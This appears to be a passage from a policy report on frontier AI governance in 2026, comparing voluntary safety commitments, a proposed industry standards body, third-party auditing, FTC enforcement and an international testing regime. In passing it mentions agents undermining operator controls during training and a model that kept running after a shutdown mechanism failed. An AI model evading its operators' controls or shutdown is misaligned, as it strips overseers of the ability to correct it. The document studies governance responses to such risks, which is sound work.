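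As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An international institution without the United States and China would have few frontier models to verify. Other leaders could still sign, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

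The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible conduct. Enforcing existing law would be quicker, but it would do little for countries such as Kenya or Moldova, which signed the statement and have no realistic way to enforce their own laws against an American developer.

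The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. OpenAI had made a similar promise at Seoul. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models.

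The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. The request is modest but useful, because the EU's code and California's law already differ on which events a developer must report.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four promises. Each company will:

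1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment means that they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
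4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing this work and receiving the reports.

The first promise responds directly to the summer's incidents. It is firmer than the Seoul version, in which companies promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". The second promise also addresses a recent complaint. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face.

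The third promise does not require an auditor to judge whether a developer's controls are sufficient. If the control is a program that alerts staff whenever an agent contacts an outside server, the auditor can confirm that the alert works and that someone responds to it. The auditor does not have to ask whether an alert is enough, or whether the model is too dangerous to run at all. The accord sets no limit on risk and, unlike the Seoul commitments, doesn't require companies to set their own. None of the four promises requires a company to publish what the auditor finds.

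The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The results could become source material for the frontier risk standard that INCITS is drafting.

Opinions of the accord differed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the companies' duties "explicit and clear". It argues that audits may reveal flaws before anyone is hurt, and could later help a court distinguish negligence from an accident. Its main complaint is that the accord doesn't explain when or how the government may intervene. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

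As Cato notes, the accord clearly assigns responsibility for each task, but it is much less clear about what the controls must achieve. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it, although the FTC could in principle treat a broken promise as deception. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. In 2023, by contrast, the White House said that managing the risks would require new laws.

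### The dates set in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. The table follows the White House statement as reported by Reuters and republished in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whether there is an auditor, if the company names one |
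| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Whether the announcement exists and what it covers |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

These dates are the easiest part of the new commitments to check. The Seoul signatories had about nine months to publish a framework, while the first deadline under the new commitments fell about three months after the signing, so a missed deadline would be apparent quickly.

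However, the auditors have to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no finished rules to audit against. The White House statement also leaves unclear whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards or each could write its own, in which case the six auditors would apply different standards.

Press accounts disagree about how firm the deadlines are. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing them, if any, are unknown. The date for the board review is even less firm because it is worded as an "aim".

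Government agencies published more practical advice in October. On the 12th, Britain's AI Security Institute issued technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Such best practice could later inform formal standards. On the 16th, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent undermines its operator's controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov groups these practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

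### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The French presidency published the resulting declaration as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, lists these signatories:

- nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom;
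- nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries but ten companies. It leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable because it comes from a government that signed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

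The signatories made three main commitments: to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository. "Common technical standards" and methods that keep pace with the models are meant to support the framework. The repository "could" hold testing protocols, risk assessments and results.

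A standard format would help outsiders compare models if it covered the method as well as the score. But the signatories did not agree on who would design the format or by when, and each would presumably decide for itself which findings are sensitive.

They named one body that could help, the international network of safety institutes. Only four of its ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) appear on the Dutch list of signatories. The network can hardly adopt a common format without the other six, which include the United States and the European Union.

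In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", together with independent evaluation. No earlier voluntary text had tied companies so closely to standards. At Seoul, companies had agreed only to contribute to international standards and take them into account. Under the Paris wording, a developer that ignored a standard recognised by the competent authority would clearly break its promise.

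For now there is little to comply with, because no authority has recognised a complete standard for frontier risk. It is also unclear which authority has the power to do so. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI it would presumably be an American one, but the US government did not sign.

Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, which is relevant to the incidents that took place during testing. However, the text contains no condition that would require a shutdown. The Seoul commitments specify when a company should stop, but not how it would stop a model that is already running. A standard could combine the Seoul conditions with the new shutdown mechanisms. The mechanisms would not reach models that people have downloaded. For those models, developers only acknowledged the risk that users may remove the safeguards.

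The third commitment is about sharing information on incidents. Governments promised secure channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation. The signatories only recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" between companies and governments, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc also notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is largely fair, because the declaration has no deadlines or penalties and much of what it promises depends on standards that do not exist. It could become more demanding without any new signature if a national authority recognised a strict standard, but the added strictness would then come mostly from the authority.

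### The Dumfries House Principles

The last of the four texts began with a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. After two months of negotiations, several developers agreed to ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British and American relations. LaCasse reported on 4 December that the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

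Under the principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. Other principles cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they did, an outsider would struggle to show that a company had not been prudent enough. The principles are further from a standard than anything the same companies signed in 2024.

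The negotiations may still have had some value. Google had stayed out of the Paris Call and Microsoft had not joined the White House accord, but both signed this time. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", so the companies evidently took the wording seriously.

### Compared with the Seoul commitments

The table compares each text with what companies had promised at Seoul in May 2024.

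| | New | Repeated | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN statement | Governments to share reports of serious incidents; a possible international institution | Safety protocols; capability thresholds, still undefined | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (on 22 September) |
| White House accord | An external auditor, a board committee, and dates for both | Risk monitoring; assigned responsibilities; work on best practice | Amazon, Microsoft and every company outside the United States |
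| Paris Call | Evaluation results in a standard format; shutdown mechanisms; compliance with recognised standards | Disclosure of capabilities and risks; outside evaluation "as appropriate" | United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI |
| Dumfries House Principles | Human dignity as a principle for developers | Safety and transparency in general terms | No Chinese company among the reported signatories |

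China's absence from the 2026 texts is a step backwards. Its government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the reported lists for the new texts includes the Chinese government or a Chinese company. On 20 September, American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. But without Chinese participation, supporters of a standard based on the new texts would have to persuade the Chinese delegation in SC 42 to accept main features that others had already settled.

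Sceptics can argue that such declarations mostly repeat one another. The Paris Call lists five earlier initiatives as its groundwork, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the UN statement from seven weeks earlier. Defenders can reply that the wording becomes more specific each time. Two promises that recur throughout the period allow a rough test of both views.

Commitments on independent testing vary in strictness. In July 2023, companies promised the White House that independent experts would carry out part of their testing. At Seoul, they agreed to explain how outsiders take part, if at all. The leaders at the UN wanted evaluators to have sufficient access, and the White House accord then added an auditor with a starting date. In the Paris Call, however, developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in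 line with existing arrangements. A company that gives evaluators little access today could therefore keep doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the looser Paris Call, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call.

The other promise is to report incidents. The G7 code of 2023 encouraged developers to report them to governments and others. Three years later, after a summer of serious incidents, the signatories in Paris agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. By then the EU's Code of Practice had already set firm deadlines for reporting. The voluntary commitments on reporting are now weaker than the rules that many of the same companies already follow in Europe.

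Neither the four promises of the White House accord nor the Paris Call repeats the central promise from Seoul, to set risk thresholds in advance and stop if they are reached. The Seoul commitments remain in place, but the companies passed up an obvious occasion to renew that promise at a time when several of them had recently weakened their own pledges to pause.

The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles therefore mostly repeat earlier commitments, with the shutdown mechanisms and the clause on recognised standards as the main exceptions. The White House accord does not, since it gives named companies specific tasks and dates. Repeating commitments can also bring in new participants. Four of the nine companies that signed in Paris (Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia) had not signed at Seoul.

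The accord is more precise about how a company should be organised, but not about the danger of its models. An internal team, an external audit and a board committee are typical of a management process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, so a standards committee could turn them into requirements fairly quickly. None of the four texts would help the committee with the harder task of deciding which test results should stop a release.

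## Who would check compliance

A standard for frontier risk will achieve little unless someone checks whether developers follow it. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. If there is a one in ten chance that anyone finds out, the penalty must exceed $500 million to make the shortcut unprofitable. Closer inspection raises the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty is enough. But neither inspection nor penalties will affect a developer over which the inspector has no authority.

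The voluntary commitments gave nobody the right to inspect or punish developers. By late 2026, there were four main proposals for filling this gap.

| | Whom it could bind | What it could inspect | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Companies that join, unless a law makes membership compulsory | Models that members submit | Expulsion, or more if a law allows it |
| Independent auditors and evaluators | Companies that admit them, or that a law requires to | Records, tests and sometimes daily work | A bad report or the loss of a certificate |
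| Existing agencies | Companies that do business in the agency's country | Documents and testimony, by legal order | Court orders, and fines in some cases |
| International supervision | States that join, and companies that sell there | Whatever the members agree on | Exclusion from members' markets |

### A Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the design. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass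 them before being deployed in the United States. Industry would fund the body, the US government would supervise it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also slow the industry if needed.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models. The shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 about a month earlier had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight, and critics thought the new body might only make that easier. Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

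By September the plan no longer included government supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on the 24th that the three companies were going ahead on their own, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the draft stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards within the industry first.

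SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which could make those commitments much less vague. For example, SAFA could replace the Seoul promise to assess models during training "as appropriate" with a fixed schedule. But the companies that made the promises would also have a large say in interpreting them.

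The table compares FINRA with both versions of the plan.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of entry to the US market | Undecided |
| Government supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | By the US government | None |
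| Inspection | Regular examinations, with power to demand records and testimony | Tests of models before release | Undecided whether SAFA will run tests itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | No deployment in the US without a pass, once the tests are compulsory | Not specified |

FINRA's power comes from federal law. In 2021 it ordered the online broker Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, over system failures and misleading information. Robinhood could not resign from FINRA and keep doing business with the public, because brokers that do so have to be members. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked a decision by SAFA could leave and continue to sell its models. The SEC's supervision also makes it harder for brokers to write lenient rules for themselves or to use FINRA against their competitors.

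Starting with a private body is practical because it can begin work without waiting for Congress and can afford good staff. Hassabis wrote that paying for world-class experts and large-scale testing would require substantial funding, mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Some members of the group planning SAFA doubted that CAISSI, the American government's small testing centre, could keep up with frontier models, but they had not decided how to divide the work with it.

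Competitors have objected to the plan. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The first round of assessments would exclude Meta and many developers of downloadable models, although SAFA could include them later if their models reached thresholds that it would set. Excluding a major competitor is unlikely to relieve the competitive pressure on the participating companies.

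SAFA was still only a plan in late September 2026. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and its enforcement powers were undecided. Press accounts differ on how far recruitment had got. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it, while 李 writes that nobody had yet formally contacted some of the people under discussion. Hassabis spoke at the launch of the Dumfries House Principles in early December, but The National's report of the event, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), doesn't mention SAFA, so there is no good evidence that it had launched by then.

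### Whether developers may cooperate

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement on how to test a model is usually defensible, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to release models more slowly is much riskier, since it withholds products from customers.

AI companies have sought antitrust relief for both safety standards and a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, according to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026). But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google,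 according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and accused the companies of seeking barriers against new competitors.

A safety standard can serve as such a barrier. In 1971 an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices also held a senior post on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which publishes the boiler code. He helped obtain a letter from the society suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. The US Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. SAFA would face the same danger if, for instance, its members wrote a security rule that only the largest developers could afford to follow.

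A 2004 law limits the damages that a standards organisation may have to pay, provided the organisation notifies the authorities and follows open and balanced procedures. The law doesn't protect the companies taking part. SAFA might have trouble qualifying if three developers controlled it, so it has a legal as well as a political reason to admit competitors and independent members.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit claiming that the companies coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is the successor to xAI.) The companies' public support for one another's statements doesn't by itself prove an agreement, and joint work on tests is a separate matter. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the companies' call for an exemption as a ruse,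 but they also propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much smaller exemption that would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, Chinese attempts to steal data, and loss of control over AI systems. The proposal has since become part of the annual defence bill, according to a source cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The exemption would make it safer to warn a competitor about a dangerous failure, but it would do little for SAFA's other tasks, such as accrediting auditors or deciding which models need an assessment.

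### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

An independent auditor can examine evidence that a developer would never publish, such as details of how it secures its model weights. California has considered two bills that would give auditors a more formal role. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or damage to property could then have used the certificate in its defence. *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper on AI governance, proposes a similar system in which companies buy supervision from private regulators that the government licenses.

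The bill's supporters, including the non-profit Fathom, hoped that specialist organisations would keep up with the technology better than a ministry could. The protection from lawsuits would also give developers a reason to volunteer for certification. But developers could look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person could find it harder to win compensation even if the certifier had made a mistake. The state would have to compare results across certifiers and remove the lax certifiers, which is difficult without agreed tests. California plans to license verifiers but still has no state standard for them to apply.

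AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to see who had audited a company and whether others had complained about the auditor, but it wouldn't prove that the auditor was competent. To establish competence, someone would have to test whether auditors can find faults, and accreditation bodies need a standard before they can do so.

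In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators would permanently have the same access to a developer as its own employees, so that they could verify its safety measures. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea.

Such evaluators could notice things that a yearly audit would probably miss. Fladgate recounts an incident on 20 September in which an automatic shutdown mechanism failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. An auditor who read the company's procedures might have concluded that the mechanism worked, while an evaluator on the premises could have examined the failure the same day and watched the repair. But OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, so a handful of evaluators would have to rely on the company's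 staff or software to decide which ones to look at.

Access also doesn't give an evaluator any authority. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the staff. They work for the government, and their agency can order a plant to shut down. An evaluator at Anthropic has access because the company allows it. Anthropic's promise would be more credible if it also specified whom the evaluators report to, on what grounds the company may send them away, and what they may publish without permission. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

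Elon Musk suggested that competitors test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skills to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find. Developers would also be reluctant to show an unreleased model to a rival.

### Who pays the auditor

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company that signed the White House accord hires its own external auditor. The company can presumably replace an auditor it finds too strict, and the auditor may want to keep the contract and perhaps sell the company other services. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other work for the American energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such extra work and created a public board to inspect accounting firms.

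Auditors can report more honestly when the companies they audit don't pay them. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other experts repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

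SAFA or a government could run a similar scheme for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the body in charge would assign auditors and have a second team repeat some of their tests. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating an evaluation of a frontier model is also harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney. If two teams disagree about a model, they may have chosen different prompts rather than been dishonest. The method works best where a standard already specifies how to run the test.

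There would also be few auditors to choose from at first. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser to SAFA, was the founder of METR, which tests models for several of the companies involved. Her knowledge would be valuable, but SAFA would need a conflict-of-interest rule before it accredited METR or its competitors.

### Enforcing promises through the FTC

Existing agencies can act without waiting for a new body. To treat a broken promise as deception, the FTC has to prove that the company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

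Suppose a developer states on its website that it tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and then releases one without the test. The claim is specific and false, and the FTC can demand internal documents to prove that it is false. The FTC also presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, so if the company argued that customers don't choose a chatbot for its biology tests, it would have to show this.

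The FTC has used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024 it accused Evolv, a security scanner company whose customers include schools, of misleading customers about how well its AI could detect weapons. The settlement prohibited unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The privacy cases show that the FTC can also enforce a company's promises about how it will behave.

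However, a first offence usually ends in an order to change the company's conduct, without a fine. The large penalties come if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled a case over its privacy promises with an order that took effect in 2012, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Seven years is a long time in AI development, and a dangerous model could cause harm long before a second case.

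The FTC's case is also limited to what the developer promised, so it would hardly have one against a developer that promised nothing. A company can also publicly withdraw a promise before acting against it. Strict enforcement may therefore encourage vaguer commitments unless a law sets a minimum. California's SB 53 has the same problem. Even if a company made no promise, the FTC can pursue practices that cause consumers substantial injury they can't avoid, but it would need evidence of actual or likely harm.

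A published standard would strengthen this route. If a developer advertised that it followed the standard, the FTC could, without a new law, compare the developer's conduct with numbered requirements instead of a general statement of intent. But the FTC would only be checking whether the claim was true, so it could not bring such a case against a developer that openly rejected the standard.

The agencies with the most technical knowledge generally lack the power to punish. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, only to contribute to best practice that could inform standards later. The European Commission, by contrast, can both test a model and fine its provider. American senators from both parties were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would require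 safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing and oversight, Asianet Newsable reported. Such a law could combine CAISSI's technical knowledge with enforcement power, and would come closer to the agency Amodei originally wanted.

### An international agency and access to markets

By late October 2026, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. The September UN statement makes much the same demand.

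The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency can inspect because states have signed agreements that allow it. If its board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI agency built this way would have a serious weakness, because the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, can each veto the Council's decisions and have no obligation to join the agency.

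LaForge and Orr therefore propose that middle powers (India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU countries) admit to their markets only models that have passed pre-deployment tests and independent audits. These countries would share laboratories and a system for monitoring incidents. A company that refused would lose their customers.

Countries have more leverage over a developer when they act together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $80 million a year in each of five countries, and the tests, the audit and the resulting delay cost it $200 million a year. If only one country demands the tests, the developer is better off leaving that country. If all five demand the same tests, leaving all of them would cost it $400 million a year, so it complies. But if each country requires its own tests at $200 million a year, the total rises to $1 billion and the developer leaves all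 five. A common standard is therefore essential to the proposal.

Shipping provides a precedent. Since 1982 a group of mostly European countries has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports. They share the results, detain unsafe ships and can ban ships that repeatedly break the rules. Their inspectors apply international conventions, so a shipowner faces much the same rules in Rotterdam as in Lisbon. A country can take part without building ships, much as India or Brazil could check models that American companies train.

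An AI model is harder to keep out of a country than a ship. Governments could stop a company from signing contracts with local banks or hospitals, but individuals might still reach its service through a foreign connection, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A ban would also deprive the country's own firms of a useful tool. The American government has made clear that it opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome, and some members might give way if it threatened tariffs. Nor would a ban affect models that a developer uses only inside the company, where the incidents of 2026 began.

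The middle powers have not yet agreed on such a plan. At the Paris meeting in November, Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi favoured more technical cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her position is compatible with shared tests but would be harder to reconcile with a rule requiring all members to close their markets to the same models.

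LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to bring a common safety agenda and clear red lines to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Britain is pursuing a wider agreement through its presidency of the G20. The National reports that Britain has spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing". WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement in Manchester in November 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement there could cover the developers that matter most, but either country could insist on removing any inspection or sanction. If the middle powers had already agreed on a common test in Geneva, they could still apply it in their own markets.
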